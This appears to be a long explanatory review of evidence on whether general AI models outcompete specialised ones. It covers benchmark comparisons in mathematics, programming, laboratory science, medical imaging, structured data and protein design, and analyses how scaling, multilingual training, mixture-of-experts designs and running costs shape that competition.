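Their evidence from ecology is less secure. The version of the jack-of-all-trades principle they cite fits some of the evolution experiments but not the comparison of a thousand yeast species. Markets do not always favour specialists either, because a cheap general model that is good enough could eliminate a specialised one that costs too much.

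The exception for specialised parts weakens the conclusion further. Some large models use only a few of their many groups of weights for each piece of text. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as evidence that even general models rely on specialisation. But customers buy such a model as a single product, and its parts do not compete with one another for revenue. If one company could combine a good protein specialist and a good laundry specialist in this way, its model could exclude both kinds of specialised competitor, and the specialisation would survive only inside that model.

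AlphaFold's success shows that concentrating on one task can produce a breakthrough, but only a direct comparison could show whether a general model with comparable resources would have failed.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) seems at first to contradict the case for specialisation. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but programs that relied on large amounts of search or learning eventually overtook theirs.

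In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers made this mistake because they worked as if the available computing power would stay the same, when it was becoming much cheaper.

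Goldfeder and colleagues accept all this. They distinguish knowing about a domain from concentrating on it. They expect that as computing power grows, developers will need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but they think such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

The methods Sutton praises are general because they apply to many problems, but a system that uses them can still be narrow. The 1997 chess program, for example, could only play chess. His examples compare ways of building a system for one task, so they do not show that a model for many tasks will beat a model for one.

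Still, if expert knowledge of law or medicine matters less and less in building a model, as the bitter lesson suggests, it does little to protect a specialised developer from a larger competitor without it. The specialised developer would have to rely on concentrating its compute, on private data or on a lower price.

Goldfeder and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks on which better performance is possible. Once a general model does a task as well as anyone needs, a specialised model can no longer attract customers by doing the task better, though it might still do it more cheaply.

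## Whether general models beat specialised ones at the specialists' own tasks

Theory does not settle whether a specialised model does its own task better than a general one, so the question has to be tested directly. Researchers have compared the two in mathematics, programming, laboratory science, medicine, forecasting and protein design. General models now win many of these comparisons, often against smaller or older specialised models. Specialised models still do better at some tasks, mainly those involving unusual kinds of data.

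### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a hospital finds that a general model reads X-rays better than a model trained on medical images. Several differences besides breadth could explain the result:

- **Compute:** The general model may be a hundred times larger, or may spend longer on each answer.
- **Data:** One model may have trained on similar X-rays, or even on the test itself.
- **Adaptation:** The hospital may have fine-tuned one model on its own X-rays and left the other as it was.
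- **Tools:** One model may be able to search the web or run programs while the other answers unaided.

Age matters too, because a newer model benefits from better training methods. Few studies account for all of these differences. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers and checked the twelve comparisons that mattered most to its conclusions. Only four of the twelve controlled for compute or even reported it, and in four, one side had information the other lacked.

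To find out whether specialisation itself helps, a researcher has to remove all these differences. But users choose among the models on sale, and a general model may be better because of its larger budget. In the earlier calculation for microbes, a generalist with a large enough budget excluded specialists that would have beaten it on equal terms. An unequal comparison can therefore show that a specialised model is losing its niche, but not that specialising was a mistake.

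### Mathematics and programming

In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and kept to the students' time limit.

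These results come from different contests, and neither company disclosed how much compute its general model used. Google DeepMind also gave its model a collection of worked solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, which partly adapted the model to the contest. General models clearly overtook the specialised systems of 2024, but nobody tested them against a specialised system built in 2025 with the same compute.

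Programming contests allow a closer comparison because one company built both kinds of system. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three systems. The first, o1, is a general model. OpenAI built the second, the specialised system o1-ioi, by training o1 further on programming problems and adding a hand-designed method for choosing among its answers. The third, o3, is a later general model without such a method. OpenAI rated all three on simulated contests from the website CodeForces and tested two of them on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where a gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

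| System | CodeForces rating | IOI points with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection method | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The system ran them on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped programs that gave identical outputs, scored the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 points on average, so this selection method added 57 points.

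OpenAI had o3 generate about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most compute. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs.

OpenAI concluded that o3's training had made the hand-designed method unnecessary. But o3 had far more training compute than o1, and the version tested on the IOI also had more recent training data, although that data ended before the contest. OpenAI did not report a version of o3 specialised for the IOI. The fairest test of specialisation in these results is between o1 and o1-ioi, where specialisation raised the CodeForces rating by 541 points. General progress from o1 to o3 raised it by 1,051 points, almost twice as much, within months.

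Hand-designed methods can still help a general model that is less capable than its rivals. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a specialised procedure, much like o1-ioi's, with the open general model gpt-oss-120b. The procedure generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. With it, gpt-oss-120b reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IOI, the first time an open model had done so.

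### Laboratory science

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Answering each question requires drawing a conclusion from laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 per cent. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent. One specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0 per cent, higher than several general models.

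Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from those of model size, training or settings. Several of the general models ran in a mode that lets them reason for longer, which may have favoured them. One bias worked against the general models, because some Claude models refused to answer certain questions about viruses and Han and colleagues marked those refusals as wrong. All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern, so they are weak evidence about specialised science models in general.

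The models' mistakes suggest why scientific training helped so little. The most common cause, at 33.4 per cent of a typical model's errors, was imprecise reading of an image, such as taking a wrong value from a curve. The second, at 21.5 per cent, was relying on familiar facts when the evidence in the question supported a different answer. Knowing more chemistry would not correct either mistake. The test depends heavily on skills that are useful in many domains, which developers of general models have a strong reason to improve.

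Shanghai AI Laboratory describes one of the four "specialised" models, its own, as a generalist. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents this model, which has a trillion weights and trained on general and scientific material together. In the laboratory's comparison on 21 biological tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and a model specialised in DNA, RNA and proteins averaged 39.24, although the specialised model did better on four tasks. Almost half of the total difference comes from two tasks, predicting how brightly proteins fluoresce and classifying enzymes by the reactions they speed up.

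The laboratory credits Intern-S1-Pro's size and broader abilities, but its comparison cannot show how much breadth contributed, because Intern-S1-Pro is also much larger than the specialised model. Both models trained on the same biological information, but the laboratory had rewritten it as more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro, which may have made it easier to learn from.

Other results in the same paper show how much the training data matter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading general models when the laboratory ran its tests, scored 10.2 and 12.0 on these biological tasks, far below the specialised model. Yet Gemini 3 Pro beat Intern-S1-Pro by about six points on each of two sets of questions about scientific images. A specialised model therefore seems most likely to keep its lead where the task depends on material that general models have seldom trained on, such as long DNA sequences. Intern-S1-Pro's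 results suggest that it may lose that lead once the developer of a large general model trains on the same material.

### Medical images

Medical studies have controlled adaptation and model size more carefully. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that handle both images and text. They paired general models with medical versions from the same family, usually of similar size. The models diagnosed diseases or answered questions about images from 12 datasets, including X-rays, tissue samples, skin photographs and eye scans. The researchers adapted the models only lightly. For diagnosis, they left each model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output.

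| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model adapted | Specialised ahead by 0.04 | Specialised ahead by 0.07 |
| Only the general model adapted, on kinds of image the specialised model knew | General ahead by 0.18 | General ahead by 0.09 |
| Both adapted, on kinds of image unfamiliar to the specialised model | General ahead by 0.05 | General ahead by 0.06 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. Chance could explain the first and last differences in diagnosis. Adaptation sometimes had a large effect. On one set of chest X-rays, it raised general models from 50.4 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, to 84.5 per cent.

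Zhong and colleagues compared an adapted general model with an unadapted specialised one because a hospital might face that choice. But a hospital with enough data to adapt one model could usually adapt the other. None of the main comparisons tests adapted versions of both on the kinds of image the specialised model was mainly trained on, where medical training should help most.

In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) compared RETFound, a family of models trained on retinal images, with general models trained on ordinary photographs. They adapted both kinds under the same training conditions. The retinal models had 303 million weights, about ten times as many as the best general models.

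| Task | Best general model | Best retinal model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart eight conditions in cross-sectional scans | 97.96 per cent | 97.29 per cent |
| Grading swelling caused by diabetes | 99.24 per cent | 99.06 per cent |
| Grading damage to the retina caused by diabetes | lower than the retinal model | 71.15 per cent |

Small general models were also good enough for a fourth task, detecting glaucoma. The retinal model did best only at grading damage, the hardest of the four tasks, which requires fine distinctions between five grades, some much rarer than others. The differences on the first two tasks were tiny. Isztl and colleagues also reported each model's best result on the data they used to monitor training, so accuracy on new patients could be lower. Still, this is better evidence than a comparison between a huge general model and a small specialised one, because the smaller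 general models did best on most of the tasks.

The general models that beat specialised ones in these two studies had all had some further training on the medical task. A hospital that followed this advice would therefore still be using a specialised model, but one built cheaply on a general model. The developers most at risk are those who spend heavily on medical training before this task-specific step. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a few general models could displace their competitors as starting points while the number of specialised versions keeps growing.

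### Tables, graphs and time series

Specialised models have done better than general ones on data with a definite structure. Reordering a table's rows does not change its meaning, for example, and designers can build a network that ignores their order. A language model processes the table as a sequence of words, in which order usually matters. Rezaee reviewed studies of nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs and time series, to see whether a language model can make up for not being designed around the data's structure.

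On tables, language models can lead when there are only a handful of examples to learn from, because they have already learned something in training about what the columns mean. As examples accumulate, methods based on decision trees overtake them at a much lower cost. Larger claims for language models have held up poorly. Tabula-8B's developers reported that their language model, which was trained on tables, beat specialised methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers later fine-tuned the same underlying model to follow instructions, using no tables, and it reached 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. They also found test material in Tabula-8B's training data.

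A graph is a set of points and the links between them, such as people and their friendships. In one experiment, researchers asked a language model the same questions about the same graphs but described the graphs in different words. Depending on the task, the wording changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points. A neural network designed for graphs avoids this problem because it works with the links directly. When the same research group used a small trained component to pass the graph to the language model, accuracy rose by as much as 73 percentage points.

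The best-controlled evidence concerns time series, such as daily electricity use. Researchers tested three well-known forecasting systems that contained a language model and found that it contributed almost nothing. When they removed or replaced it, the systems usually forecast better across 13 datasets and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. Shuffling the input hardly changed the original systems' forecasts, although the order of events should matter a great deal in forecasting.

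Rezaee also found cases where text-based models did better. MoLFormer, which trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of letters and symbols, beat graph networks at predicting several chemical properties. A language model also beat its competitors at filling in missing links between facts, but it was given descriptions that they were not. Rezaee argues that language models do well when text can preserve the structure that matters, as chemical notation can at a large enough scale, and badly when it cannot.

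Rezaee concludes that no evidence of general replacement holds up when researchers test for structure directly. The support for that conclusion is somewhat weaker because he selected the papers alone, 40 per cent of them were preprints with no confirmed journal or conference, and many of the experiments used language models far weaker than today's best. He also applies a stricter standard than a customer would, because he asks whether a model carries out the same kind of computation as the specialised design. A customer who wants accurate forecasts has reason to care about a difference in computation only if it makes the forecasts less reliable or more expensive.

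General developers can also add a specialised part to their own model. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for time series, and it beat four general models that lack one on all nine scientific tasks that the laboratory reported. On one task it scored 99.5 out of 100, while the best of the other models scored 72.5. The laboratory did not test the model with the component removed, so some of the lead may come from the model's training data. Rezaee describes changes of this kind as relocating specialisation rather than eliminating it. But a company that sells only forecasting models still has to compete with any general model that has a good forecasting component.

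### Protein design

The case for specialised AI often relies on proteins, because AlphaFold predicted their shapes so successfully. Designing a new protein is a different problem and usually takes three steps. The designer chooses a shape that might perform the intended function, finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and predicts which candidates are worth making in the laboratory. Each step has its own specialised models. RFdiffusion, published in 2023, is a well-known model for designing shapes.

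In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general models could design both the shapes and the sequences of proteins using only reasoning and code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose the candidates. A partner company made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model.

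The two rates come from separate experiments, and success varies greatly with the target. In OpenAI's test, 18 of the 35 successful proteins attached to one target and only one attached to another. Finding out whether GPT-6.2 or RFdiffusion designs better shapes would require testing both on the same targets, with the same methods for the later steps.

OpenAI's second laboratory test was easier because it started from existing antibodies. Its models wrote new sequences for the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 redesigned versions attached. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 could still attach.

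OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests, which do not involve making any proteins. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these success rates:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7 per cent | 27.8 per cent (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9 per cent | 17.1 per cent (Proteina) |
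| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93 per cent | 50 per cent (DiffDock-L) |

The result in the first row comes from a research model that OpenAI has not released. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. RFdiffusion is also about three years older, so its developers did not have the methods and computing power of 2026. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised parts of some tests.

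Its models remain weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task that made AlphaFold famous. On current evidence, specialised models therefore keep a niche in structure prediction, but their niche in designing shapes is much less secure.

Within biology, the line between general and specialised models is a matter of degree. *AMix-2* (2026) presents a model that handles both text and protein sequences as a replacement for separate models that each do one protein task. According to an announcement from the podcast Latent.Space, another protein model, ESMFold2, beat systems specialised in how antibodies attach to their targets. Both models are broader than the systems they are meant to replace but narrower than GPT-6, so they face competition from both narrower and broader models.

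### When a general model uses a specialised tool

A general model that can run programs could play superb chess by passing every position to a chess engine and repeating the engine's move. It would beat any human player but would still need the engine. OpenAI's first protein test was partly like this, because specialised models did two of the three steps. The result does not show how many designs would have worked if GPT-6.2 had also written the sequences and chosen the candidates.

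Rezaee calls this orchestration, distinguishes it from replacement, and thinks it is where language models are making the most progress. He describes one system, MLE-STAR, that competes in data-science contests by finding existing machine-learning models, combining them and testing improvements. It won medals in 64 per cent of the contests in its evaluation, but the models it had chosen still made the predictions.

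Developers can also connect the two kinds of model more closely. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* explains what a protein probably does by feeding the output of ESM3, a specialised protein model, into the general language model Qwen3. ESM3 supplies knowledge drawn from millions of protein sequences, so Qwen3 did not have to learn protein biology from scratch, according to the Arc Institute. Qwen3 makes the system's reasoning readable.

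Coexistence depends more on whether people or other models still use the specialised model than on where the computation happens. A protein model that GPT-6 calls a million times a day has a niche, even if no person ever uses it directly. Whether that niche supports the model's developer depends on who pays. Many scientific models are free, so their use can grow without earning anything. The company that owns the general model can also switch to a rival's tool or build its own.

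Some of what Rezaee classes as orchestration is therefore replacement from a competitor's point of view. He includes cases in which a language model writes a program that does the specialised work. When o3 writes a program to check its own answer, or GPT-6 writes code to work out the shape of a protein, no other developer's model takes part, so the work no longer provides a niche for a specialised model.

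Han and colleagues tested eleven models on their laboratory questions with and without tools. With tools, all the models could search the web, and ten could also run code. Every model did better with tools, but Gemini 4 Argon improved only from 54.9 to 56.1 per cent, while a weaker model, Qwen3.8 Flash, rose from 36.6 to 45.5. In total, tools turned 708 wrong answers into right ones and 250 right answers into wrong ones. Neither side had tools in the earlier comparison between general and specialised models, so tools cannot explain the general models' lead.

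### Whether the gap closes as models grow

Most of these comparisons are snapshots of two models at particular sizes. To find out whether scaling removes a specialised model's advantage, researchers would have to enlarge both kinds of model and track the difference. Rezaee defines that difference as

Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

N is the models' scale, measured by their size or the amount of training data. L is the loss, a measure of error. When Δ(N) is positive, the specialised model is more accurate at that scale.

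Many studies show that a general model's loss falls as the model grows, but we can't tell from this alone how the gap between general and specialised models changes. In the hypothetical cases in the table below, the general model always improves in the same way, and only the specialised model's progress differs.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the general model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
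| Specialised model that does not improve | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Specialised model that improves equally | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Specialised model that improves faster | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Specialised models will probably improve too. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model that OpenAI built before its GPT-6 experiments. Larger versions trained on more data did predictably better on protein tests, just as larger language models do better on text. Comparing each new general model with the same old specialised one, such as RFdiffusion, leaves out any progress in specialised models.

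Rezaee searched for but did not find any studies that had enlarged a language model and a comparable specialised model together and measured the gap between them. The closest was a study of moving solid objects. It compared a network that had the geometry of rotation built into its design with one that did not, at various amounts of compute. Neither was a language model, but the study shows that researchers could measure Δ(N) this way.

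Even a full measurement of Δ(N) would not show which models will survive, because it compares models of equal scale. In the middle case in the table, the specialised model is better at every scale, but a large general model, with a loss of 0.35, still beats a small specialised one, with a loss of 0.40. If developers of specialised models can afford only small ones, their advantage at equal scale will not be enough for those models to survive. To predict coexistence, a researcher would also need to know how large a model each kind of developer can afford.

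The experiment that Rezaee proposes as a first step keeps the scale fixed and makes the task harder. He would measure

Δ(c) = L_general(c) − L_specialised(c)

where c is the complexity of the structure in the data. The researchers would generate artificial data from known rules, so that no model could have memorised the answers. All the models would receive the same information and the same number of examples. What would vary is how a model learns about the structure: from its design, from an instruction in plain language or from worked examples.

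The experiment would also test directly whether a model respects the structure. If x is a table, π(x) is the same table with its rows in another order, and f is the model's prediction, the measure is

max over π of |f(x) − f(π(x))|

If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain with the rows in one order and 40 per cent with them in another, and no two orders differ by more, the measure is 0.3. It is always 0 for a model whose predictions don't depend on row order.

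Rezaee expects the specialised model's lead to grow as the structure becomes more complex. If the lead stayed flat, or rose and fell without a pattern, that would be evidence against his hypothesis. If it did grow, developers of specialised models would know better which tasks to concentrate on, but only for models of the size tested. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger models to learn whether the lead lasts.

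## What scaling does to trade-offs in training and running a model

Making a general model larger changes how it competes with specialised ones in three ways. Its developer has more weights and training to divide among tasks, and training on one task may do more to improve performance on others, an effect called transfer. Both changes weaken the trade-off between tasks. But every answer also takes more computing, and the higher running cost creates a trade-off between quality and price.

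### Why tasks compete during training

Two tasks can need the same weight to have different values. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w. Its error on task A is (w − 1)² and its error on task B is (w − 3)², so A needs w to be 1 and B needs it to be 3. If the developer trains the model on both tasks, w settles at 2, where training on A pushes it down and training on B pushes it up with equal force. Researchers call these conflicting gradients. (A gradient is a calculation of how the error changes with each weight.)

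Extra capacity can remove the conflict. If the model gains a second weight, u, that affects only task B, B's error becomes (w + u − 3)². With w at 1 and u at 2, both errors are zero.

Conflicts also cause forgetting during fine-tuning. If the developer trains the one-weight model on A and then only on B, w moves from 1 to 3 and the model loses what it learned about A. A second weight reduces the forgetting but does not prevent it, because fine-tuning on B moves both weights.

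| Model and training | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, A only | 0 | 4 |
| One weight, A and B together | 1 | 1 |
| One weight, A and then B | 4 | 0 |
| Two weights, A and B together | 0 | 0 |
| Two weights, A and then B | 1 | 0 |

Forgetting can be temporary if the old material stays in the training data. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion weights on different languages in stages. Some started with English alone and added the other languages later. Each time new languages were added, the models got worse at the earlier ones, then recovered. The order of the languages made little difference to the final results, apart from an advantage in English that came from seeing more English text. A company that fine-tunes a model only on court judgments leaves out the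 old material, so the model can't recover in this way.

### What an extra language costs

Languages are a convenient test of breadth because researchers can add them one at a time and measure the effect on the others. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) added languages while keeping the model's size fixed, and tested whether it could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. Accuracy then fell as they added more, averaging 67.7 per cent with 100 languages, compared with 71.8 per cent with 7. They called this decline the curse of multilinguality. A wider model with 30 languages matched the original with 7, but a still wider one with 100 languages did not. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to its vocabulary, which had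 stayed the same size while covering many more languages.

The effect is severe in tiny models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model with only 1.49 million weights to turn spellings like "tmrw" into standard words. Across ten languages, the average score was 0.312 when the model learned one language, 0.316 with two and 0.191 with twelve, a 40 per cent fall from the peak. The fall was 52 per cent when Rahbar held the total amount of training data fixed. Two further languages, Spanish and Italian, scored higher when the model learned more languages, but in both the model introduced more errors than it corrected.

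The harm from adding languages often shrinks or disappears in larger models. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports on models that received extra training in several languages after their main training. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights did not clearly get worse as languages were added. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, did, but only at calling software tools. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read text as images. Adding languages hurt performance in the original four, but using a larger model more than made up for the loss on all five tests.

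How the developer divides the data also matters. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about 40 per cent made the models worse at the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, the models did hardly any worse in those languages, even with English at 60 per cent. The trade-off came from dividing a fixed supply of text, and adding more text largely removed it, much as more resources can hide the trade-off between how many offspring a bird has and how well it survives.

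They also increased the number of languages in the 3-billion-weight model from 25 to 400, while keeping the amount of English fixed. The loss on English text stayed at 2.678 when each language's share matched its share of the available text. It rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, when they gave rare languages a larger share.

The largest of these studies estimates how much a model must grow to avoid such losses. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights. They fitted this formula for the loss in one language:

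L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data were. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments. φ was 0.11, so each added language uses some of the model's capacity. ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns others.

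To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a model needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which leaves 32 per cent less text for each language. By the same formula, the model must be about 18 per cent larger to go from one language to two, about 2 per cent larger to go from 10 to 11, and about 0.2 per cent larger to go from 100 to 101.

Transfer differs greatly between pairs of languages. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages that Longpre and colleagues compared, and languages that share a script generally interfered less with each other. But whether one language helped another did not predict whether the second helped the first. If other tasks behave the same way, training a model on programming might help it with law even if training it on law does nothing for its programming.

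There may be no mathematical reason for the curse of multilinguality to be large. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, studied embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Their construction takes the numbers for a concept, such as "dog", and attaches a short tag for the language. The number of clearly distinct tags grows exponentially with tag length, so about 30 extra numbers per word would be enough for 7,000 languages. This shows that a model has room to keep languages apart while lining up their meanings. The proof does not cover how a model learns each language's words and grammar from limited data.

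### The budget a general model needs

As in the earlier example of ten tasks, a general model needs a budget of p to match p specialists that each spend 1 on a different, unrelated task. It needs less if the tasks overlap. The generalist microbe could win with a smaller budget because it could combine a little food from every resource. But an AI model that comes second at every task earns nothing if every customer chooses the best model for the task.

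If specialists have different training budgets, the general model's budget has to equal the sum of theirs, so one specialist with a large budget can count for as much as dozens with small ones. The formula of Longpre and colleagues gives a measured example of how much transfer between tasks can save. The tasks are languages, and the unit is the training compute or size of a model for one language.

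| Languages | Training compute for separate models | Training compute for one model | Size of the one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 44 | 2.6 |

Combining ten languages saves only about 7 per cent of the training compute. The general model is also 1.7 times the size of each specialised one, so each answer takes more compute. On these figures, the main training advantage for a developer of general models would be a larger budget rather than transfer between languages. Other tasks may overlap more or less than languages do, and the formula comes from models far smaller than today's best.

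The largest training budgets could let one general model match many specialist models, even if learning one task did not help with others. For example, a general model trained for $300 million could match 100 specialists that cost $3 million each, if the money were spent equally efficiently. The real ratio is uncertain because the leading companies do not publish the training compute of their general models.

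Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, propose a limit of the same kind:

R × C ≤ f(B)

Here R is a model's reliability within a domain, C is the number of domains it covers and f(B) is a limit that rises with its computing budget, B. This trade-off is a conjecture. It has not been proved, but is supported by the example of a model with 37.5 million weights that only analyses the bending of beams, and whose outputs always had the correct structure. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not guarantee specialists a lasting niche. Reliability cannot exceed 100 per cent and customers pay for a limited number of domains, so a large enough budget could let one model cover them all reliably.

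The calculation also assumes that specialists start from scratch, when many can fine-tune a general model instead. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for single languages, using models with 2 billion weights. Fine-tuning a multilingual model gave better results up to between 144 billion and 283 billion training tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that point, training on the one language from scratch worked better, though the researchers do not know why. When a company releases a better general model that others can fine-tune, it also makes good specialised models cheaper to build.

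### Dividing capacity among experts

A model normally uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides some of its layers into groups of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them. A model with 32 experts can therefore store far more than a model without them while doing about as much computing per token.

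Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether this lets a model learn more languages with less loss of performance. They trained 64 configurations with different numbers of experts, active weights and languages, and measured how much worse a model became at 12 languages when it also learned another 188. They kept the amount of text in each of the 12 the same.

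| Experts per layer | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83 per cent smaller. Results on tests of the models' abilities were less consistent, and on two of the tests, experts helped less with 200 languages than with 12. Models with experts also need much more memory. The largest one Dag and colleagues trained used 1.15 billion weights per token but had to store 21.23 billion.

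A developer that aims for the best average across languages may leave specialists a niche in particular languages, even when it has enough compute to prevent this. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the compute, the average loss returned to its earlier level, but 32 of the original 50 languages were still worse off. Keeping all 50 at least as good as before took 2.32 times the compute. Both figures are lower than the 3.8 times that Longpre and colleagues estimated for the same fourfold increase in languages, partly because Dag and colleagues gave the added languages less text.

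Models from different developers use their experts differently. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts became active for text from different domains, and scored each domain from 0, if it used the same experts as the others, to 1, if it used entirely different ones. Medical questions scored 0.58 in a large Qwen model and 0.31 in DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model keeps medicine relatively separate, which may protect its medical ability from interference, while DeepSeek-R1 shares more of its capacity across domains. They caution that separation alone does not make a model perform well.

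Experts each hold part of a model's weights, but they usually have the same basic design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, tested whether different domains need different designs. They let training find the best activation function for each dataset, which is a simple curve that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. They then fixed the curves, which took only 128 numbers to describe, and trained new models with them.

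The tailored designs beat the standard one on all seven datasets of ordinary text, program code and mathematics. Curves tuned on ordinary text also worked well for code, but those tuned on mathematics did badly on both text and code. In another test, with 56 types of mathematics question, tailored curves improved accuracy by 1.3 per cent for a model trained on all the types and by 3.5 to 7.5 per cent for models trained on a single type.

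A specialist model can have a design that suits its domain, while a general model with one design has to be a compromise between domains. This is some evidence for a trade-off that more training data would not remove. But Teney and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models with only 40 to 120 million weights each, and do not know whether the benefit of a specialized design lasts at larger sizes. They also hope to combine several designs within one general model, which would remove the specialist's advantage.

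### Why a better model costs more to run

For each token, a computer performs about two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses. A model with 7 billion active weights needs about 14 billion operations, and one with 70 billion needs about 140 billion. The larger model also needs more memory and often has to run on several chips at once. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

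Increasing the training budget raises the cost of using a model, but less than proportionally. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, and earlier research found that developers should increase weights and tokens at about the same rate. A compute budget 100 times larger then trains a model with 10 times the weights on 10 times the data, and each token the model produces costs about 10 times as much.

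The number of tokens matters too, because many models can reason for longer before they answer. The table shows several models from Meta at different levels of reasoning effort. The figures come from a comparison titled *Meta* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that scores models on an index of nine tests.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
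| Muse Wonder, maximum | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Muse Wonder, high | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Ember, maximum | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |
| Muse Ember, extra high | 34 | $0.12 | 3.5 |

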